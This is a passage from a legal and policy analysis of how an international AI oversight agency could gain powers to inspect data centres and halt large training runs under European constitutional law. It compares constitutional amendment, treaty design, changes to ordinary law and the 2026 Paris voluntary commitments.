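| Closed list of powers | High: the list may omit new methods and dangerous smaller models | 72 hours to prove that the run will pass the threshold | A broad definition of training, an adjustable threshold and a five-day pause | Power over dangers that nobody foresaw |
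| National authorities | Low in a willing state, very high in a hostile one | 25 hours | Deadlines, agency inspectors at every visit, and meters that report to both bodies | Access to a site that a government is determined to protect |
| Judicial warrants | Moderate at hidden sites, low where a sealed store exists | Ten hours, mostly waiting for daylight | A sealed store, a judge on call and night entry to server halls | Cases that rest on secret intelligence alone, and hidden runs that finish within hours |
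| Remedies | Low: reasons given to companies reveal something about detection | None, unless a judge suspends the order | No automatic suspension, interim rulings within 72 hours and closed hearings | Occasional wrong suspensions |
| Parliamentary approval | Grows for as long as the list stays out of date | None here; often two years or more for a new power | Adjustable limits and a 90-day emergency power | Protection between the emergency power's expiry and ratification |
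| Right to leave | None during membership, severe afterwards | None here | A year's notice, a halt in chip deliveries and continued inspections | Control over a departing state that already has enough chips |

Remedies hinder the agency least, provided that complaints do not suspend orders automatically. Warrants also hinder it little at monitored sites, which is perhaps surprising, since they seem the most obvious obstacle to a fast inspection. National authorities delay an inspection by about a day if they do their job, but can block it entirely if they don't. The right to leave does not hinder the agency from day to day, but could eventually do it great harm.

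The closed list and parliamentary approval are the most burdensome combination because each worsens the other's drawbacks. Suppose the Frankfurt logs showed that the customer was using a finished model to plan cyberattacks, not training one. The agency could do nothing until parliaments approved a new power, unless the case met the conditions of the 90-day emergency clause. A longer initial list would make this delay less likely, but it would also make the treaty harder to get through parliament.

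The delays caused by the national authority and the warrant requirement mostly overlap, because the official who receives the agency's request also prepares the warrant application. He can also obtain electricity records and call the police, which the agency cannot do. Abolishing the warrant while keeping the national authority would save ten hours at most. However, using both increases the risk of a leak, because the authority, the judge, the court staff and the police all learn about the search.

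Remedies partly offset the drawbacks of the closed list. A parliament is more likely to accept the five-day pause if a tribunal can lift it and the company is compensated for a mistake. But the right to leave weakens monitoring, since a departing state could seize the sealed stores on its territory. The agency could keep encrypted copies abroad while a German court held the key. That would protect the records from destruction, but the agency could not read them if the departing state withheld the key.

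## Amending the constitution or avoiding a transfer of powers

In the Frankfurt case, the agency with all six features ordered a halt 107 hours later than the agency with direct powers. People who expect a single model to be able to kill millions will find it strange to accept this delay to comply with German rules on searches. Parliaments and voters can amend constitutions, and have often done so to join a treaty. If they refuse, the agency can be no stronger in any country than the most restrictive constitution allows.

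In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports part of this objection. He warns that international rules may cover only the most flagrant risks, and that some decisive changes in AI might take hours or even seconds. But his main example is Iran, which was bombed even though few people doubted the nuclear inspectors' principal findings. The inspectors' good access and reputation did not resolve what to do about a state that rejected the rules, and neither would amending a European constitution. An amendment would help more when an official in a willing state is slow to act, or when a hidden cluster could finish its run overnight.

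### France's single sentence

The French Constitutional Council ruled on the International Criminal Court on 22 January 1999. Seven weeks later the government introduced the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1999), a bill with one operative sentence. That sentence became Article 53-2 of the constitution, which lets the Republic recognise the court's jurisdiction "under the conditions laid down by the treaty signed on 18 July 1998".

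Article 53-2 makes an exception for one treaty, the Rome Statute, and leaves the constitution's other articles unchanged. It does not mention immunities, amnesties or the Prosecutor, and the exception probably also covers any conflict the judges overlooked. The amendment became law on 8 July 1999, 167 days after the ruling, and France ratified the statute in June 2000. This did not delay the statute, which took effect only in July 2002.

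France could add a similar sentence to its constitution for an AI treaty, and it could then accept inspectors who enter a data centre without a French escort. If the sentence referred to the treaty signed on a certain date, it might not cover a power over finished models that the parties added five years later, so the Constitutional Council might have to examine the addition. Leaving out the date would avoid that, but the French parliament would then be approving powers without knowing what they were.

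The speed of the 1999 amendment also depended on unusual political agreement. Jacques Chirac, the conservative president, and Lionel Jospin, his Socialist prime minister and rival, presented the bill together. An amendment needs 555 votes if all 925 members of both houses vote in a joint session. The 2024 election left no group with a majority in the National Assembly, so a government seeking the amendment would need support from several parties that agree on little else, with a presidential election due in spring 2027.

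### Where amendments fail

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal structure from amendment by any majority. In its Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court inferred from these protections that Germany may not let an international body extend its own powers and must be able to leave it. Even a two-thirds majority in both chambers therefore could not abolish the closed list of powers or the right to leave, and it probably could not remove the Bundestag from decisions on widening the mandate.

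The other features are easier to change. Article 24 already allows Germany to pass an ordinary law letting an international body address companies directly. An amendment could weaken the warrant requirement, since in 2004 the court upheld an amendment that loosened the protection of the home to allow listening devices, although it struck down much of the law implementing it. An amendment could also change court review. In 1970 the court upheld one that sent complaints about secret telephone surveillance to a body appointed by parliament instead of the courts.

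For the Frankfurt inspection, such an amendment would save only two and a half hours more than a change to ordinary law. The warrant and the wait for daylight together delay the inspection by ten hours, and the Bundestag could recover seven and a half of them by relaxing the rule against night searches, which is ordinary law. A constitutional amendment needs the votes of 420 of the Bundestag's 630 members. After the February 2025 election, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together held 413 seats, seven too few, so they would need votes from the Left party or the far-right AfD. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag changed the constitutional limits on debt in its last days, because the parties in favour knew they would lack a two-thirds majority in the next one.

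Irish voters must approve every constitutional amendment in a referendum, and they distinguish between treaties. On 7 June 2001 they voted on two at once. About 64 per cent approved membership of the International Criminal Court, while 54 per cent rejected the EU's Treaty of Nice. They approved Nice in a second vote 16 months later. They also rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it 16 months later. An AI agency with one clear purpose might do as well as the criminal court did. Voters would be harder to persuade if the agency sent foreign inspectors into Irish data centres, and the companies that own the data centres can afford to campaign against it.

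In Denmark, transferring powers too vague to count as "specified" would require amending the constitution. Two parliaments would have to approve the amendment, and then a majority of voters, making up at least 40 per cent of the electorate, would have to support it. In 1939 a new constitution failed even though about 92 per cent of voters supported it, because they made up 44.5 per cent of the electorate and the rule then required 45. Denmark last amended its constitution in 1953.

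A treaty that depended on constitutional amendments in France, Germany, Ireland and Denmark would need all four to pass. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance, which seems generous, the treaty would have a 41 per cent chance of success.

### The cost of a faulty ratification

Defenders of careful drafting can point to the Unified Patent Court, whose treaty governments signed in February 2013. The treaty could take effect only if the countries ratifying it included Germany, France and Britain, the three with the most patents. The German law approving the treaty turned out to be void because it lacked a two-thirds majority, so every other country had to wait.

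To fix the defect, the Bundestag only had to pass a new approving law with enough members present, which it did in November 2020, 44 months after the first vote. Opponents complained again, but in the summer of 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to block the law. Preparations took until 2023, when Germany completed its ratification in February and the Unified Patent Court opened in June. By then Britain, which had ratified in 2018, had left the project as part of its withdrawal from the EU. Britain might have left in any case, but an AI treaty delayed by four years could also lose a country whose chips or laboratories it needs.

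This case supports a limited agency less than it first appears to. The German judges objected to the vote, and they would have had the same objection to a patent court with half the powers if the Bundestag had approved it in a nearly empty chamber. Four of the ten years had also passed before the first German vote. The French amendment of 1999 took less than six months, so amending first can be much faster than ratifying by the wrong procedure.

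The patent court example supports settling the required majority before anyone votes. If a German government has the support of two-thirds of the Bundestag, it should ratify the treaty with that majority even if its lawyers think an ordinary majority is enough. If it cannot get two-thirds, it has to know whether the treaty would be safe from constitutional challenge without them, and narrower powers for the agency then become valuable. Negotiators should also avoid making the treaty's entry into force depend on any single country's ratification, unless the agency would be useless without that country. That might be true of a few European states, including the Netherlands because of its lithography machines.

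### Ireland's change in ordinary law

A third possibility is to change an ordinary law and leave both the treaty and the constitution as they are. In *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ireland blocked the ratification of CETA by 4 votes to 3, but agreed by 6 to 1 that changes to the Arbitration Act would remove the obstacle.

Enforcement of tribunal awards was almost automatic because of a convention. It obliges Irish courts to treat the awards like their own final judgments, with no exception for public policy (Gupta, 2025, *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025*). The majority found that this undermined the Irish courts' constitutional role. Justice Hogan proposed letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award that "materially compromised" the state's constitutional identity, the fundamental principles of its constitutional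 order, or its duty to give effect to EU law.

The government published a bill in December 2025, and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 17 June 2026, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026). An award now needs the High Court's permission to be enforced, according to Mondaq's *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). Enforcement is excluded if it would compromise Ireland's constitutional order or the autonomy of EU law. Any appeal goes directly to the Supreme Court and requires that court's leave.

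Ireland has still not ratified CETA. Two days after the President signed the act, Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for Sinn Féin, and her assistant Sárán Fogarty asked the High Court to stop ratification. The government said it did not intend to ratify without giving a day's notice (The Irish Times, *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan’s Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard*, 2026). Three judges began hearing the case on 27 October (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade*, 2026), and no ruling has been reported since. The President could have asked the Supreme Court to examine the bill before she signed it, which would have taken up to 60 days. A favourable ruling would have protected the act from later challenges.

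Changing the ordinary law took 43 months from judgment to signature, far longer than the French constitutional amendment. Most of that time passed before there was a bill, so the delay was political.

Gupta notes that the act does not define "constitutional order", so the High Court must work out case by case which awards to refuse. The act also omits Hogan's word "materially", so judges might refuse awards more readily than he proposed. Each refusal could put Ireland in breach of the convention that requires it to enforce awards. In *Costello versus Government of Ireland*, the Dublin law professor Oran Doyle suggests that the ruling may reduce the range of obligations Ireland can accept without amending its constitution.

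An Irish law for the AI agency could use the same device:

> **Section 5.** (1) The national authority shall apply to the High Court for leave to enforce any suspension that the agency requires. The court shall decide within 24 hours.
>
> (2) The court shall refuse leave if enforcement would materially compromise the constitutional order of the State or the autonomy of European Union law.

A 24-hour wait is 5 per cent of a 20-day training run like the one in the Frankfurt case. If the company's computers are already idle under a five-day pause, the run doesn't advance during the wait. A court's refusal of permission is a bigger problem. Article 7(4) of the sample treaty protects a state from the presumption of bad faith in that case, but Ireland would still be obliged to the other parties to suspend the training run. Negotiators could write the Irish grounds for refusal into the treaty. Other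 governments would accept that only if they trusted each other's courts, and some don't.

A domestic law can fix how an international decision takes effect inside a country, but it can't help when the constitution forbids the international commitment itself. Cotter, a law lecturer at Keele University, recalls *Crotty v An Taoiseach*, in which the Supreme Court required a referendum before Ireland could cede external sovereignty. The economist Raymond Crotty had challenged the Single European Act, a treaty that, among other things, committed European governments to coordinate their foreign policies. The treaty was due to take effect in January 1987, but all twelve members had to wait until July, after the Irish had voted in favour. An AI treaty that let a council of states dictate Ireland's position on chip exports might meet the same objection, which is another reason for the sample treaty's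 rights to object and opt out.

### The Paris commitments

States can also avoid these problems by not transferring any powers. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting continued talks from the G7 summit in Évian in June and ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety.

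ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, gives the most detailed account of the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents and agreed to study a separate mechanism for international cooperation.

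Some promises apply only to developers or only to governments. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, help qualified outside experts evaluate them, and build ways to interrupt their operation. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

In a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that "everyone" had made commitments. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the states that signed the call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on that list. The EU had no official representative there. The call remains open to others.

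No parliament has to ratify such a declaration, and it transfers no powers for a constitutional court to examine. The declaration can still improve detection. The Frankfurt inspection began after an engineer used a confidential channel, and the Paris governments have promised to open similar channels. A shared record of test results would also give the agency's founders better evidence for choosing thresholds.

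Voluntary access can be deeper than compulsory access. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. A developer that cooperates can explain its model, remove safeguards for the test and lend its engineers. Inspectors with a warrant get the files but not this help, and the developer's lawyers may resist them.

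But the developer decides which model the evaluators see, and for how long. According to Libnanews (2026), the communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. A company can therefore withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, or stop cooperating when a competitor gets ahead. The promised interruption mechanisms let a company switch off its own model but give nobody else the right to order a shutdown. The pledges also would not bind a developer who hides a computing cluster, since he would never have signed them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and several missed the deadline without any formal penalty.

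Even without a treaty, governments could give companies more reason to keep their promises. They could require any company that wants a public contract or time on a public supercomputer to accept outside evaluation, and end the arrangement if the company shuts the evaluators out. Each state would be acting under its own law. However, the largest developers may not need either benefit, and a government that depends on a company's models will hesitate to drop that company.

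### Which route for which agency

The routes produce very different agencies.

| Route | Time in the closest precedent | Political risk | Powers it can provide | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | France: under six months to amend, about 17 to ratify | High where a referendum or a two-thirds majority is needed | Entry without an escort or a prior warrant, but no unlimited mandate in Germany | Catching hidden runs that finish within hours |
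| Treaty with the six features | Often two years or more; a void German approval cost the patent court 44 months | Moderate, mainly over which majority the treaty needs | Inspections, pauses and suspensions through national authorities | Supervising large data centres |
| Change in ordinary law | Ireland: 43 months, with a lawsuit still pending | Moderate: few votes needed, but easy to challenge | The treaty's powers, unless a national judge refuses | Joining a treaty whose only defect is its domestic effect |
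| Voluntary commitments | Paris: under five months from the first talks | Low at the start, higher once a promise becomes expensive | None | Testing models and sharing information |

The choice between the first two options depends mostly on the threshold. If the agency must prevent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with 11,700 chips needs 100 days. Even the full 107-hour difference in the Frankfurt case is less than 5 per cent of that time, so amending several constitutions to save it would not be worthwhile. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 16,000 chips finishes in 17.5 hours. The ten hours that remain after adding a five-day pause to the treaty are 57 per cent of the run. If somebody can find the cluster in time, the case for an amendment is then much stronger.

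States can choose different routes. The main treaty could contain the six features, and an optional protocol could allow entry without a warrant in countries that had amended their constitutions or did not need to. France might join the protocol years before Denmark. Developers who wanted to hide something would then have a reason to prefer Denmark, so the protocol would help most if the countries with the largest stocks of chips joined first.

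The voluntary work can start immediately and need not delay the treaty unless governments treat it as a substitute. They might, because a minister can claim progress by making a public pledge without asking parliament for anything.

A serious accident could also create majorities that do not exist now. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany amended its constitution within about four months to finance a €100 billion fund for its armed forces. Governments would be wise to draft a protocol and the necessary amendments before such an accident, since lawyers who start drafting during a crisis are more likely to leave out the limits that the German court would require.
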